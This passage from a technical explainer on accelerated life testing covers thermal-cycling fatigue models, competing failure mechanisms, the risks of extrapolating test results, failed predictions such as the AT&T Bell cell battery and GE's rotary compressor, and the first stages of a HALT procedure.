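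Part of this spread comes from the activation energy. Hallberg and Peck give a version of the last formula with 0.65 eV, which would raise its predicted life from 10 years to nearly a century. They found that this version predicted shorter lives than observed under mild conditions, and that their own formula fitted better. But the comparison favoured their formula, because they had fitted its constants to the new data and left those of the other formulas as published. Which row is right might not matter for a chip that only has to survive ten years in a temperate office, but it determines whether the test was long enough for a product that must last 40 years.

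The humidity in the formula is the humidity at the surface of the chip. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a share of the most that air at that temperature can hold, so a warm chip lowers the relative humidity around it. In Blish and Durrant's example, air at 50% humidity in a 20 °C room has a relative humidity of only 10% inside a computer at 50 °C. They calculate an acceleration factor of about 81,400 between that computer and a test at 130 °C and 85% humidity, with humidity contributing a factor of 323. But 10% is far below the 30% at which Peck stopped trusting his formula, so the figure is hard to take literally, even if Peck was right that the error would be on the safe side.

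The same effect can weaken a test. If the chips in the chamber give off much heat, the air at their surfaces is drier than the chamber's instruments show, and corrosion is slower than the engineers think. They can reduce the problem by powering the chips only part of the time.

### Repeated heating and cooling

Some products fail because their temperature keeps changing. A circuit board and its components expand by different amounts when they warm up, so the solder joints between them shear slightly, then shear back as they cool. After enough repetitions, a crack grows through the joint. The Arrhenius formula does not describe this damage, because most of it comes from the movement rather than time spent at a high temperature.

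The Coffin-Manson model takes its name from L. F. Coffin and S. S. Manson, who studied metal fatigue. Escobar and Meeker trace it to work on parts in the hot section of jet engines. In its basic form, it relates the number of cycles to failure to the amount by which the metal permanently deforms in each cycle. Since that deformation is difficult to measure in a small joint, engineers usually substitute the temperature swing, ΔT:

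N = δ / (ΔT)^β

N is the number of cycles to failure, δ is a constant for the material and the test set-up, and β determines how strongly the size of the swing affects life. The acceleration factor is

AF = (ΔT_test/ΔT_use)^β

Suppose a test cycles a product between −40 °C and 125 °C, a swing of 165 degrees, and the product's temperature varies by 40 degrees each day in use. The ratio of the two swings is 4.125. With β = 2, which Escobar and Meeker cite for some metals, the acceleration factor is 17, and 1,000 test cycles correspond to about 47 years of daily use. With β = 5, which they cite for the plastic around integrated circuits, the factor is about 1,194, and the same test corresponds to more than 3,000 years.

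The exponent depends mainly on the type of material that breaks. Blish (1997), in *Temperature cycling and thermal shock failure rate modeling*, found that measured values fell into three fairly narrow ranges, which Blish and Durrant also list. The table gives factors for the same swings of 165 and 40 degrees.

| What breaks | Exponent β | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ductile metal, such as solder | 1 to 3 | 4 to 70 |
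| Hard alloys and the compounds that form where two metals meet | 3 to 5 | 70 to 1,194 |
| Brittle material, such as silicon or its glassy insulating layers | 6 to 9 | 4,900 to 346,000 |

One component can contain all of these materials, so one chamber cycle may equal a few days of service for the solder and several centuries for the silicon. A silicon crack in the test is probably irrelevant to a product whose temperature swings by only 40 degrees, but a cracked solder joint after the same number of cycles could be a serious warning.

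The simple formula also assumes that the whole swing does damage. For small movements, a material stretches elastically and returns to its original shape. Blish and Durrant therefore subtract the elastic part of the swing, ΔT₀, from both temperatures in the ratio:

AF = [(ΔT_test − ΔT₀)/(ΔT_use − ΔT₀)]^β

If the first 20 degrees were elastic, the ratio in the example would be 145/20, and the factor for β = 2 would rise from 17 to 53. If the first 40 degrees were elastic, daily use would cause no fatigue, even if the test produced many failures. Engineers usually ignore the elastic part, assuming it is much smaller than the full swing. This assumption holds more often in the test than in normal use, but the resulting error makes the product look less durable than it is.

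### Cycling speed and peak temperature

Cycling speed matters for solder because it is used close to its melting point. Metals begin to creep, or deform slowly under a steady load, at roughly 40% of their melting temperature in kelvin. Libot and Milesi (2025), in *A New Efficient Thermomechanical Reliability Model for Lead-Free Solder Joints*, calculate that a common tin-silver-copper solder is at 45% of its melting temperature at −55 °C and 80% at 125 °C. It therefore creeps throughout the test, and longer holds at each temperature give it more time to creep. Each rapid cycle tends to do less damage, so a quick test overstates how well the product will perform.

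In 1969 the IBM engineers Norris and Landzberg extended the Coffin-Manson model to allow for this:

AF = (ΔT_test/ΔT_use)^β × (f_use/f_test)^(1/3) × exp[Ea × 11,605 × (1/T_max,use − 1/T_max,test)]

f is the number of cycles per day and T_max is the highest temperature in the cycle, in kelvin. The last term has the form of Arrhenius's formula, and Norris and Landzberg's constant for it corresponds to about 0.12 eV. Suppose the 165-degree test runs 24 cycles a day and peaks at 125 °C, while the product goes through one 40-degree cycle a day and peaks at 60 °C. With β = 2, the swing contributes 17, the frequency 0.35 and the peak temperature 2.0. The factor is about 12, so the 47 years from the simple formula become 32.

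Engineers who take these constants from a handbook should check them against the original paper. NIST gives the activation energy in the last term as around 1.25, about ten times Norris and Landzberg's value. That would raise the factor in this example from 12 to more than 7,000, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. Blish and Durrant give about 0.01 eV, roughly a tenth of the original value, which would lower the factor to 6.

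Even the right constants apply only to products like those in the original tests. Norris and Landzberg worked with solder that was mostly lead, which European rules have since largely removed from electronics. Other researchers have refitted the formula to lead-free solder, but Libot and Milesi advise against applying the results to other assemblies or test cycles, because the constants depend on both.

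Their own experiments, in which they held boards at each extreme of temperature for 15, 30 or 120 minutes, suggest why. Joints that failed within about 100 cycles failed sooner when the holds were longer, but for more durable joints the effect levelled off. A fixed power of the frequency, such as the one-third power in the formula, doesn't level off, so it can't describe both groups.

Lee, Wu and Chiang (2016) report that the formula is also inaccurate when the temperature changes very rapidly, and may even predict the opposite of what happens. Solder responds differently to fast deformation, and the formula counts cycles per day but has no term for how fast the temperature changes within a cycle. Sudden changes in a material's properties also limit the model. If the temperature swing in the test crosses the glass transition of a plastic part and the swing in service does not, the test strains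 a softer material that expands more per degree than the one the customer will have. In that case, Blish and Durrant recommend other methods, such as simulating the stresses in the part on a computer.

### The formula follows from the mechanism

Each of the four models depends on a constant specific to a failure mechanism, and often to a material. An engineer can't determine this constant from the oven's settings or from the fact that the product failed.

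Suppose a powered chip develops an open circuit after 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity, and its owner wants to know how long a similar chip would last at 25 °C and 50% humidity with the same current. If the aluminium corroded, Peck's 1986 constants give 81 years. If electromigration opened a gap in the wire, humidity played no part and Black's equation applies. Blish and Durrant put the activation energy at 0.7 to 0.9 eV for aluminium with some copper, and at 0.5 to 0.6 eV for aluminium with a little silicon. The midpoints of these ranges give 21 years and about 4 years, respectively.

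If fatigue broke a connection, the 1,000 hours are meaningless, because the chamber heated and cooled the chip only once, which the Coffin-Manson model would count as a single cycle. The direction of the effect can also differ between mechanisms. Escobar and Meeker mention products that fail by drying out. Testers speed up that failure by lowering the humidity, so a damp chamber would make these products last longer. The owner therefore has to find out what opened the circuit before choosing a formula.

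## How a second failure mechanism spoils the prediction

If chips in the same test break for different reasons, no single acceleration factor can convert the results to normal use, so finding out what broke one chip is not enough. Sometimes both mechanisms also occur in normal use, but the test speeds them up by different amounts. In other cases, the test creates a mechanism that would never occur in normal use.

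### Two mechanisms that respond differently to heat

Suppose a manufacturer tests chips at 125 °C and finds a constant failure rate of 0.001 per hour, which means an average life of 1,000 hours. Mechanism A, with an activation energy of 1.0 eV, causes 90% of the failures. Mechanism B, with 0.3 eV, causes the other 10%. Customers will use the chips at 25 °C.

An engineer who treats every failure as A gets an acceleration factor of about 17,600 from the Arrhenius formula and predicts a mean life of 17.6 million hours, or 2,000 years. But the same rise in temperature speeds up B by a factor of only 19. The correct method is to divide each mechanism's rate by its own factor and add the results. The table gives the rates in failures per billion hours of operation (FIT).

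| Mechanism | Rate at 125 °C | Acceleration factor | Rate at 25 °C | Share of failures at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.0 eV) | 900,000 | 17,600 | 51 | 1% |
| B (0.3 eV) | 100,000 | 18.8 | 5,320 | 99% |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 186 | 5,370 | 100% |

The mean life is about 186,000 hours, or 21 years, so the first prediction was almost 95 times too long. After ten years of continuous use, 38% of the chips would have failed instead of the predicted 0.5%. The engineers would also have worked on the wrong problem, because eliminating A would hardly change the failure rate in service.

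Heat accelerates mechanisms with a high activation energy the most, so they tend to dominate a hot test, while those with a low activation energy dominate in service. In this example, the two mechanisms cause equal numbers of failures at about 86 °C, and B causes more at every lower temperature.

Averaging the two activation energies does not fix the prediction. Weighted by their shares of the test failures, they average 0.93 eV, which gives a predicted life of 8.9 million hours. Estimating the activation energy from a second group at 150 °C doesn't help much either. That group would fail 5.2 times as fast as the first, which implies 0.96 eV and a life of 11.7 million hours. A third group at a temperature between the two would probably not reveal the mistake, because the apparent activation energy changes only from 0.93 to 0.98 eV over that range. The bend in the line that would reveal B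 is at lower temperatures, where nobody has tested.

The engineer could make a cautious estimate by assuming that B caused every failure, but that gives 18,800 hours, about a tenth of the true figure, and might lead the manufacturer to reject a good product. The engineer would also have to know that B exists, and if the test ends after ten failures, there is a 35% chance that B caused none of them.

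### A mechanism that only the test creates

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of plastic insulation for high-performance electromagnets. The insulation was intended for use at 50 kilovolts per millimetre, and the testers applied five levels between 100.3 and 361.4. On logarithmic scales, life fell along a roughly straight line as the voltage rose, except at the highest level, where a new failure mode appeared. Insulation engineers thought the likely cause was heat build-up that did not matter at lower voltages. Escobar and Meeker left the results from the highest level out of their analysis.

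Meeker warns that a new failure mode at high stress, if nobody recognises it, makes the conclusions too optimistic, even though the extra failures make the product look worse. Keeping these failures in the data shortens life at the high-stress end of the fitted line, which makes the line steeper. A steeper line gives a longer life when it is extended to normal use.

A study of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) had the same problem with two stresses at once. The testers put 50 LEDs under each of six combinations of temperature and current, from 61 °C and 30 milliamps (mA) to 130 °C and 40 mA. They counted an LED as failed when its light output dropped to 60% of the starting value. None had reached that level by the end of the test, so they extrapolated each LED's declining output to estimate when it would. They wanted to predict life at 20 mA and a much lower temperature.

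A new failure mode appeared at 130 °C and 40 mA, the harshest combination of temperature and current. According to Escobar and Meeker, engineers who at first included those data got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use. An analysis of related data produced the model whose interaction term led it to predict shorter lives in normal use than in the test. Meeker's corrected analysis of the LEDs leaves out both the harshest group and the interaction term.

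A simplified case shows how one bad group can distort the estimate in either direction. Suppose a product lasts 16,000 hours in normal use, and each step up in temperature or current halves its life. The testers run four groups:

| Temperature | Current | Life from the original mechanism | Life in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step up | 1 step up | 4,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 2 steps up | 1 step up | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
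| 1 step up | 2 steps up | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 2 steps up | 2 steps up | 1,000 hours | 200 hours, because of a new mechanism |

A model that treats the effects of the two stresses as independent, fitted to the logarithms of the four test lifetimes, predicts about 120,000 hours in normal use, more than seven times the true lifetime. With an interaction term added, the model matches all four results exactly but predicts 3,200 hours in normal use, less than the product lasted in the mildest test.

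The interaction term produces this result because it accounts for the 200 hours by making heat more harmful at high current. The same term makes heat less harmful as the current falls, and at normal current the model implies that heating the product would make it last longer. If the testers leave out the fourth group, the simple model gives the correct 16,000 hours. They could not get that decision from a formula, because it depends on knowing that those units failed in a different way.

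### One activation energy for a whole device

For decades, many engineers predicted the reliability of electronics without separating the failure mechanisms. *The Influence of Temperature on Microelectronic Device Failure Mechanisms* (Pecht, 1993), a report for the US Army, traces much of this practice to the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-217. Most of the handbook's models for chips multiply a base failure rate by factors for quality, temperature and voltage. The temperature factor rises exponentially, as in the Arrhenius formula, and is often the only stress term that affects the result. Engineers derived one activation energy for the whole device by taking a weighted average over its mechanisms.

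Pecht argues that no such average can be meaningful, because the acceleration factors of the mechanisms in a device vary from 6.5 to 503. Heat slows some mechanisms, including one in which a strong electric field gives electrons enough energy to damage a transistor's insulating layer. Pecht gives this "hot electron" damage an activation energy of −0.06 eV. Between 25 °C and 125 °C, its acceleration factor is 0.56, so the damage takes almost twice as long in the oven. An engineer who assumes 0.7 eV for the whole device will use a factor of 938.

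This mistake can also lead to worse designs. A designer who believes that cooler is always better may add a cooling system, with its cost and weight, and shorten the life of a device that fails mainly because of hot electrons. For corrosion, Pecht calculates that a device can last 29 years at any temperature from 40 °C to 160 °C, depending on how much of the time it is switched on. Running the device keeps it dry, so a formula with temperature as its only stress omits an equally important factor.

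Pecht also doubts that separating the mechanisms is enough, because published activation energies for a single mechanism vary so much that he thinks the predicted reliability has little meaning. For electromigration, his table runs from 0.24 to 2.56 eV. Part of this spread reflects real differences between materials, such as 0.5 eV for aluminium with small grains and 1.0 eV for large-grained aluminium under a layer of glass, so an engineer who knows the material can narrow the range. However, the values for aluminium with 1% silicon include 0.58 and 0.96 eV, and the acceleration factors for those two values differ about 40-fold between 25 °C and 125 °C. An engineer who has identified the mechanism correctly therefore still takes a risk by using a number from a table.

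The chip industry has since accepted much of this criticism. Its standards body, JEDEC, now publishes guidance that starts from the physical causes of failure, such as *Reliability Qualification of Semiconductor Devices Based on Physics of Failure* (2025). But JEDEC's *Methods for Calculating Failure Rates in Units of FITs* (2021) still allows engineers to use a default activation energy when they cannot determine the right one.

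### Sorting the failures

Engineers have to sort the failures by cause before they can give each mechanism its own factor. Otherwise they can miss wear-out, as Meeker's example of a product called Device-G shows. Of 30 units tracked in service, 15 failed from electrical surges and 7 from wear, and 8 were still working. Although wear caused about a third of the failures, a single Weibull curve for all of them has a shape parameter of 0.93, which suggests a nearly constant failure rate and no wear-out.

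After sorting, engineers analyse one mechanism at a time and treat failures from all the others as censored. If the rates are constant, they estimate each one by dividing the number of failures from that mechanism by the total running time of all the chips. Suppose the chips in the first example run for a combined 10,000 hours, with nine failures from A and one from B. The estimated rates are 9/10,000 per hour for A and 1/10,000 per hour for B.

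Whitman, an engineer at the statistical software company JMP, applied this method to 48 gallium nitride transistors tested at 320, 337 and 355 °C. One failure mode had an activation energy of about 2.4 eV and the other close to 6 eV. The 6 eV mode became more common as the temperature rose, but it was expected to contribute negligibly at the intended operating temperature of 150 °C. Sorting the failures by mode also showed what the manufacturer would gain from a redesign. If engineers eliminated the 2.4 eV mode, the transistors could run at about 240 °C for five years, with an upper confidence limit of roughly 1 in 1,000 on the share that would fail.

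A long extrapolation is still imprecise when the failure modes are separated. For the 2.4 eV mode at 150 °C, Whitman's best estimate of the share failing within five years was about 5 in 10²², while the upper confidence limit was 1 in 1,000. The best estimate is too small to have practical meaning, and only the upper limit is much use to a buyer.

The method assumes that engineers can tell the causes apart after a unit has failed, which may be difficult if the failure burned away the evidence. It also assumes that the mechanisms are independent, but Pecht describes how electromigration can push metal through a chip's protective coating, which lets corrosion begin. If engineers treat the corroded chips as censored when they analyze electromigration, they remove the units in which electromigration had gone furthest, and they will overestimate how long the rest would last. Engineers cannot tell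 from failure times alone whether two mechanisms are independent, because each unit fails only once.

Sometimes two processes weaken the same part together, so the failures can't be sorted by cause. Escobar and Meeker give the example of two chemical reactions that both contribute to the damage. They recommend measuring each reaction separately, where possible, to find out how temperature affects it.

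### Adding the rates

The calculation in the first example follows the "Sum-of-the-Failure-Rates" method. JEDEC prescribes this method in its online catalogue, *Standards & Documents Search*, for users of its guide JEP122, *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016). The guide lists failure mechanisms with their activation energies or acceleration factors, so that engineers who have only accelerated test data can estimate a system's failure rate.

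The simplest form of the sum assumes constant failure rates. If a mechanism causes wear-out, the engineer has to add the rates separately for each age. The engineer can equivalently multiply the shares of units that survive each mechanism. If 95% of units would survive ten years of one mechanism and 70% would survive ten years of another, then 66.5% would survive both, provided the mechanisms are independent.

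The sum also requires enough failures from each mechanism, and the mechanism that matters most in service may cause the fewest failures in the test. In the example with nine failures from A and one from B, the prediction depends almost entirely on the single B failure. Even if both activation energies are exactly right, a 95% confidence interval for B's rate corresponds to a mean life at 25 °C of 34,000 to 5.4 million hours.

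A common way of allowing for small samples can hide this uncertainty. The formula in *calculation semiconductor failure rates*, a guide from the chip maker Renesas, applies a separate acceleration factor to each mechanism, adds the failure rates and raises the total by a margin that depends on the total number of failures. For ten failures at 60% confidence, a level often used in the industry, the margin is 15%. For B's one failure alone, it would be about 100%. The method therefore corrects the main error in the 17.6-million-hour prediction but makes the new estimate look more certain than it is.

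Engineers can't sort failures by mechanism if nothing fails. A typical qualification test runs 77 chips for 1,000 hours at high temperature and usually ends with no failures. At 60% confidence, such a result at 125 °C means a failure rate at 25 °C below 0.7 FIT if the activation energy is 1.0 eV, below 13 FIT if it is 0.7 eV, and below 630 FIT if it is 0.3 eV. The test provides no evidence about which activation energy is right, so the limit on the failure rate depends mostly on the value the engineers assumed beforehand.

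### Keeping the stress low enough

Sorting and adding can correct for a mechanism that appears only at high stress, if someone recognises it. Keeping the stress below the level where the mechanism starts is safer. Pecht notes that some mechanisms operate above 125 °C but not in the normal range of −55 °C to 125 °C, and such failures only use up test units that could have provided useful information.

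A test at lower stress also better represents the mechanisms that do occur in service. At 85 °C, B would cause 52% of the failures in the first example instead of 10%, so an engineer would be unlikely to miss it. But the mean life in the test would rise from 1,000 to about 13,800 hours, and a manufacturer testing 100 chips would wait about two months for ten failures instead of four days.

Escobar and Meeker suggest partly avoiding this problem by raising two stresses moderately, which can save as much time as raising one severely. However, this requires a model of how the stresses act together, and the LED study showed that engineers can get that model wrong too.

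To stay below the limit, engineers also need to know where it is. For some materials they can measure it directly, as with the temperature at which a plastic softens. For a new product they may have to find it by testing, and the useful range may be very narrow. Meeker describes a new type of integrated circuit whose makers wanted to know its life at 100 °C. They tested 50 devices at each of five temperatures from 150 °C to 300 °C, but saw failures only at 250 °C and 300 °C. One lesson he draws is that too much stress can cause new failure modes. If 300 °C was too hot, only the failures at 250 °C would be usable, and engineers cannot estimate an activation energy from failures at a single temperature.

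Complete systems make the problem worse, because they contain many materials and the most delicate one limits the stress testers can apply to the whole system. Meeker lists accelerated life testing of whole systems among the field's pitfalls. Most accelerated tests therefore use materials or single components, which have fewer failure mechanisms and tolerate more stress. Engineers who then add up the components' failure rates to predict the system's life assume that it will fail because one of its parts fails, not because of how the parts work together.

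## What justifies the extrapolation, and products it failed

After sorting the failures and keeping new mechanisms out of the test, an engineer still has to predict how long the product will last at a stress nobody tested. Escobar and Meeker say this extrapolation always needs justification, either from a physical or chemical theory of how the stress affects the failure mechanism or from long experience with the same mechanism, the same kinds of stress and similar products. A "known" mechanism can therefore be one that engineers can explain or one they have learned to recognise and have followed for years.

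### Two formulas that fit the same results

A good fit to the test results does not justify the extrapolation. Suppose a manufacturer makes insulation for use at 100 volts and tests it at 200, 250 and 300 volts. Its engineers consider two formulas for the insulation's life. In the first, life is inversely proportional to the sixth power of the voltage. In the second, each extra volt shortens life by about 2.4%.

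| Voltage | Typical life, power formula | Typical life, exponential formula |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 250 | 262 hours | 296 hours |
| 200 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 100 (use) | 64,000 hours | 11,400 hours |

The formulas agree at both ends of the test and differ by 13% in the middle. With ten failures at each voltage and a typical spread of lives (a lognormal σ of 0.5), the typical life at 250 volts has a standard error of about 16%, so the engineers can't tell which formula is right. They would need roughly 100 failures at each voltage for the gap between the formulas to be twice its standard error. Yet one formula predicts a life of more than seven years in use, and the other predicts 16 months.

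Testing closer to normal use helps more than testing more units. At 150 volts, the predictions are 5,600 and 3,400 hours, so the difference is much easier to see. But the engineers would wait five to eight months for the result and still have no data between 100 and 150 volts.

A theory of how voltage damages the insulation might settle the choice, and so might experience. If the manufacturer had sold the same insulation for 20 years, its engineers would know whether it usually failed in the second year or the eighth.

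Adding terms to improve the fit is no substitute for either, as the interaction term in the LED analysis showed. Escobar and Meeker have generally found simple models with the right shape more useful than elaborate ones with many constants.

### Theory and experience

Escobar and Meeker prefer theory where it exists, but they say engineers often lack the detailed knowledge and the time and money to acquire it. A theory also covers only the mechanism it describes. A chemist may know exactly how an adhesive weakens with heat, but the product could still fail earlier because its casing cracks.

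There is a reasonable case for relying on experience. Engineers trust Arrhenius's formula for motor insulation largely because of its long record, and Peck fitted his humidity formula to published results instead of deriving it. Engineers limited to formulas derived from theory would lose many of their most dependable predictions.

Engineers with enough experience may not need a formula. Suppose an older pump typically lasted 500 hours in a test and 20,000 hours in service, so each test hour stood for 40 hours of use. If its successor lasts 800 hours in the same test, the manufacturer can predict 32,000 hours in service. Meeker, Escobar and Hong develop a statistical method of this kind in *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability*. The method links life-test results to field data such as warranty returns, and they illustrate it with a newly designed product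 that has two failure modes.

This approach requires field data, meaning records of failures in real service and the amount of use in which they occurred. Peck's 61 comparisons compared one set of test conditions with another, so they support a prediction about an office less than one might expect from their number. Field data are also harder to interpret than test data. Escobar and Meeker expect product lifetimes to vary more in the field than in the laboratory because customers treat their products differently.

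The product must also stay much the same. Meeker and colleagues' method applies to a future product in the same use environment, and the pump calculation would fail if the new pump had a plastic bearing that wore out in a different way. Even a gradual change of material can matter. Peck's constants underestimated the life of later chips in improved epoxy, but a change of supplier could just as easily make old constants overestimate it.

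### Comparing broken parts

Engineers check whether a test reproduces the failures customers see by taking apart failed units from the test and from customers. *Reliability Design of the Newly Designed Reciprocating Compressor for a Refrigerator* (Woo and O'Neal, 2006) describes compressors that were locking up in customers' homes. In the returned units, the suction reed valve, a thin strip of steel that lets refrigerant into the cylinder, had cracked and broken.

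Woo, an engineer at Samsung, and O'Neal built a simplified refrigeration circuit and ran 20 compressors in it at more than twice the normal pressure and 30 degrees above the normal temperature. One failed after 8,687 cycles. The broken piece of its valve was similar in shape and location to those from the returned units. The engineers traced the fracture to the valve's weak material and to the sharp edge of the plate it struck each time it closed.

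They also compared the shape parameters of the field failures (1.34) and the test failures (1.87) and judged them similar. This similarity is much weaker evidence than the broken valves. The test value comes from at most two failures, so its standard error is at least 1, and many unrelated mechanisms would also have produced values that looked similar.

Woo, Pecht and O'Neal (2009), in *Reliability Design and Case Study of a Refrigerator Compressor*, reported on another compressor that locked up both in the laboratory and in the field, this time with a worn crankshaft. The failure mode was the same as before, so an engineer who had not opened the compressors might have applied the valve's acceleration factor to the crankshaft.

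However, reproducing a failure does not establish the acceleration factor. Woo and O'Neal calculated a factor of 20.9 for the valve test by multiplying 5.3 for pressure by 3.9 for temperature. For the first number, they assumed that life is inversely proportional to the square of the pressure. For the second, they used an activation energy of 0.56 eV, which they describe as well known. Neither number came from tests of this compressor at several stress levels.

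The engineers redesigned the valve and tested again. Three of 30 compressors failed within 17,000 cycles, and the engineers attributed the failures to a scratch on the crankshaft. After they hardened the crankshaft with heat, a third group ran for 29,000 cycles without a failure. From this they calculated that 1% of the redesigned compressors would fail within 12.9 years, which met their target of ten. But if life were inversely proportional to pressure to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, the same test result would give 8.5 years, below the target.

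Escobar and Meeker recommend this kind of recalculation, which they call sensitivity analysis, for any input the engineers are unsure of. Meeker applies it to field data on bearing cages, the parts that hold a bearing's balls or rollers in place. Of 1,703 cages in service, six had failed, and the specification allowed no more than 10% to fail by 8,000 hours. Six failures are too few to determine the shape parameter, so he tried several values. The fitted curve reaches 10% at about 6,500 hours with a shape parameter of 1.5, at 4,000 hours with 2, and at 2,600 hours with 3.

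All three figures fall short of the specification, so the engineers had reason to worry whichever value was right, although the first shortfall could be due to chance. The number of spare parts to order depended much more on which value they used. Sensitivity analysis can show which decisions are safe despite an uncertain input, but only for the inputs that someone thinks to vary. Varying the pressure exponent from 1.5 to 3, for example, won't show the effect of a mechanism that is missing from the model.

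### Evans's two warnings

In 1977 R. A. Evans wrote in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* that accelerated tests may be "the only game in town", but that this does not justify using them. According to Escobar and Meeker, he meant that an urgent need for an answer cannot replace a physical model or empirical evidence.

Engineers are most tempted to extrapolate when a product is new and has no field data. *Statistical Considerations in Predicting Operating Life from Accelerated Life Tests* (1988), the summary of a talk from AT&T Bell Laboratories, explains that accelerated tests are at first the only way to estimate reliability for new materials or processes. The talk adds that most physically plausible models relate test time to service time in a highly nonlinear way. A single acceleration factor would then be wrong even if the engineers had identified the mechanism correctly.

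In his second warning, from 1991, Evans called acceleration factors of 10 "not unreasonable" but much larger ones "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". HBK, which sells reliability software, similarly considers a factor of 500 possible but unlikely to yield useful information.

Many engineers in electronics ignore this limit. For example, Peck gives a factor of 708 for a mild climate, and Blish and Durrant give one of 81,400. Electronic Design's *Explaining Accelerated Aging* describes cutting a ten-year life test to four days. That is a factor of about 900 in calendar time, or 380 if the product runs ten hours a day.

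Evans's figure of 10 is a rule of thumb, but there is a mathematical reason to distrust large factors. If engineers overestimate the activation energy in the Arrhenius formula by 25%, the factor they calculate is the true factor raised to the power of 1.25. A true factor of 10 becomes 18, which is tolerable, but 1,000 becomes 5,600 and 10,000 becomes 100,000. An error of 25% is not extreme, since the confidence interval for Device-A's activation energy extended that far on either side of the estimate.

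A large factor can still be useful if the product has enough margin. A chip that survives 1,000 hours in Peck's test needs a factor of only 88 to last ten years, so it would still last long enough if the calculated factor of 708 were eight times too high. A product that must last 50 years needs a factor of 438, which leaves much less room for error. Chip makers also sell similar parts in large numbers, so they have more chances than most manufacturers to compare predictions with returns.

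A margin of this kind does not protect against a second failure mechanism, because that mechanism's acceleration factor may be close to 1 even when the first mechanism's factor is large. Meeker and Escobar (1998) wrote in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that extrapolation raises "serious concerns" even when engineers use a physically based model.

### A battery meant to last 70 years

In 1972 AT&T adopted a radically new design of lead-acid battery, known as the round cell or Bell cell. An accelerated test had predicted a life of 70 years, and a new epoxy seal around the terminal posts was expected to lower maintenance costs. According to Meeker, hundreds of thousands of the batteries went into service during the 1970s. Problems began in 1978, before the oldest had reached a tenth of their predicted life, and AT&T had to replace a large proportion of the batteries.

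At Evans's factor of 10, the engineers would have had to test the batteries for seven years to cover 70 years of use. If they ran a shorter test, they must have used a larger factor, extrapolated beyond the end of the test, or both.

Meeker does not identify what failed. The engineers may have misjudged how quickly one mechanism works at normal stress, or the test may have left out another mechanism. An accurate prediction for the battery's plates, for example, would not have guaranteed that the epoxy seal would last as long. Because the design was radically new, AT&T also had no earlier round cells in service to show that the prediction was far too high.

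### GE's refrigerator compressor

In the early 1980s, General Electric (GE) was losing market share in refrigerators. Between 1983 and 1986 it designed, tested and began to produce a cheaper rotary compressor, which uses a turning rotor instead of a piston. In *Cold Competition*, Magaziner and Patinkin (1989) presented the project as an example of how investing in technology could keep jobs in the United States. They noted that nobody had ever mass-produced anything to tolerances as fine as the compressor required.

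Priest and Sanchez describe what is evidently the same project, without naming the company. The manufacturer needed the new refrigerator as soon as possible. By their account, nobody had used a rotary compressor in a refrigerator before, and the company had never made the powder-metal parts the design required. If so, GE had little relevant experience to support an extrapolation.

GE stopped its accelerated testing after a year without a failure. By 1987 more than a million of the compressors were in service. The first one failed after a year and a half, and Meeker says virtually all of them would have failed prematurely. GE replaced every compressor it could find, at a cost of more than $450 million.

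Accounts of the cause differ. Woo and O'Neal write that rotary compressors from GE and the Japanese company Matsushita were locking up in 1987, and that oil sludge blocked the capillary tube, the narrow pipe that lowers the refrigerant's pressure before it cools the cabinet. In *Bad GE fridge compressor design from the 80s question*, a hobbyist forum thread, one anonymous contributor blames powdered-metal rotor parts that wore badly and another blames the oil. The thread is weak evidence, though worn parts and sludge could both have contributed.

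The absence of failures in the test is a clue. Meeker doesn't say how many compressors GE tested or how long they typically last, but an example shows what a year without failures would imply. Suppose that half of all the compressors would have failed within five years of normal use, that the distribution of their lifetimes has a shape parameter of 3, and that GE tested 100 of them for a year.

| One year of testing equals | Share expected to fail in the test | Chance that none of 100 fails |
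|---|---|---|
| 1 year of use | 0.6% | 57% |
| 2 years of use | 4.3% | 1% |
| 5 years of use | 50% | practically zero |

Under these assumptions, a year without failures is likely only if the test hardly accelerated the mechanism that later destroyed the compressors. That could have happened if sludge formed through a slow reaction in the oil that depended little on how hard the compressor worked, or if most of the wear came from starting and stopping but the test ran the compressors continuously. In either case, the engineers could have correctly calculated a large acceleration factor for some other mechanism, but it would have been irrelevant to these failures, as in Evans's warning.

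It is less clear whether GE overlooked warning signs. Neither Meeker nor Woo and O'Neal say whether its engineers opened the compressors that survived the test, or what they saw. The engineers had no broken parts to examine, but they could have measured wear in the working ones. If the rotor parts were wearing, measurements after six months and a year might have shown how long they would last.

The engineers would still have had to choose the right part to measure. Woo and O'Neal could start from broken valves that customers had returned, but GE had no returned rotary compressors to study until customers were using the new refrigerators.

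## Highly accelerated life testing finds weaknesses, not lifetimes

With highly accelerated life testing (HALT), a manufacturer's engineers can break a few prototypes and study what failed, instead of waiting for customers to return broken parts. The consulting engineer Gregg Hobbs coined the name in 1988, after calling the practice "design ruggedization" for 18 years. Hobbs (2008), in *HALT and HASS The Accepted Quality and Reliability Paradigm*, contrasts HALT with compliance testing, in which engineers hope to see no failures so that production can begin.

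The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023), which reprints an international standard from 2013, says the word "life" in highly accelerated life testing (HALT) is a mistake. It calls HALT a "limit" test because HALT measures how much stress a design can take, not how long the product lasts. The current edition of the international standard, IEC's *Methods for product accelerated testing* (2023), also uses "limit", but many engineers still say "life".

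### The five stages

Suppose engineers have four prototypes of an electronic controller that must work between 0 °C and 50 °C, and they test cold first. *What Is A Typical HALT Procedure?*, from the test laboratory DES, starts at 10 °C and goes down in 10-degree steps. Ansys' *Planning a HALT* recommends holding each temperature for at least ten minutes, plus the time for a functional test, and switching to 5-degree steps near the limit. If a functional test takes five minutes, testing at the six temperatures from 10 °C to −40 °C takes at least an hour and a half, not counting the time to cool the controller.

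The controller works at −30 °C, stops at −40 °C and starts working again when the chamber warms up. ESPEC's *Glossary of Reliability Terms* calls this a soft failure. The operating limit is the last level before a soft failure, so the controller's lower operating limit is −30 °C. If the controller had not restarted after warming up, the engineers would have found its destruct limit, the level at which damage is permanent.

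In the hot steps that follow, the controller's display goes blank at 100 °C and recovers at 90 °C, so its upper operating limit is 90 °C. The margin, the difference between an operating limit and the specification, is 40 degrees at the hot end and 30 at the cold end.

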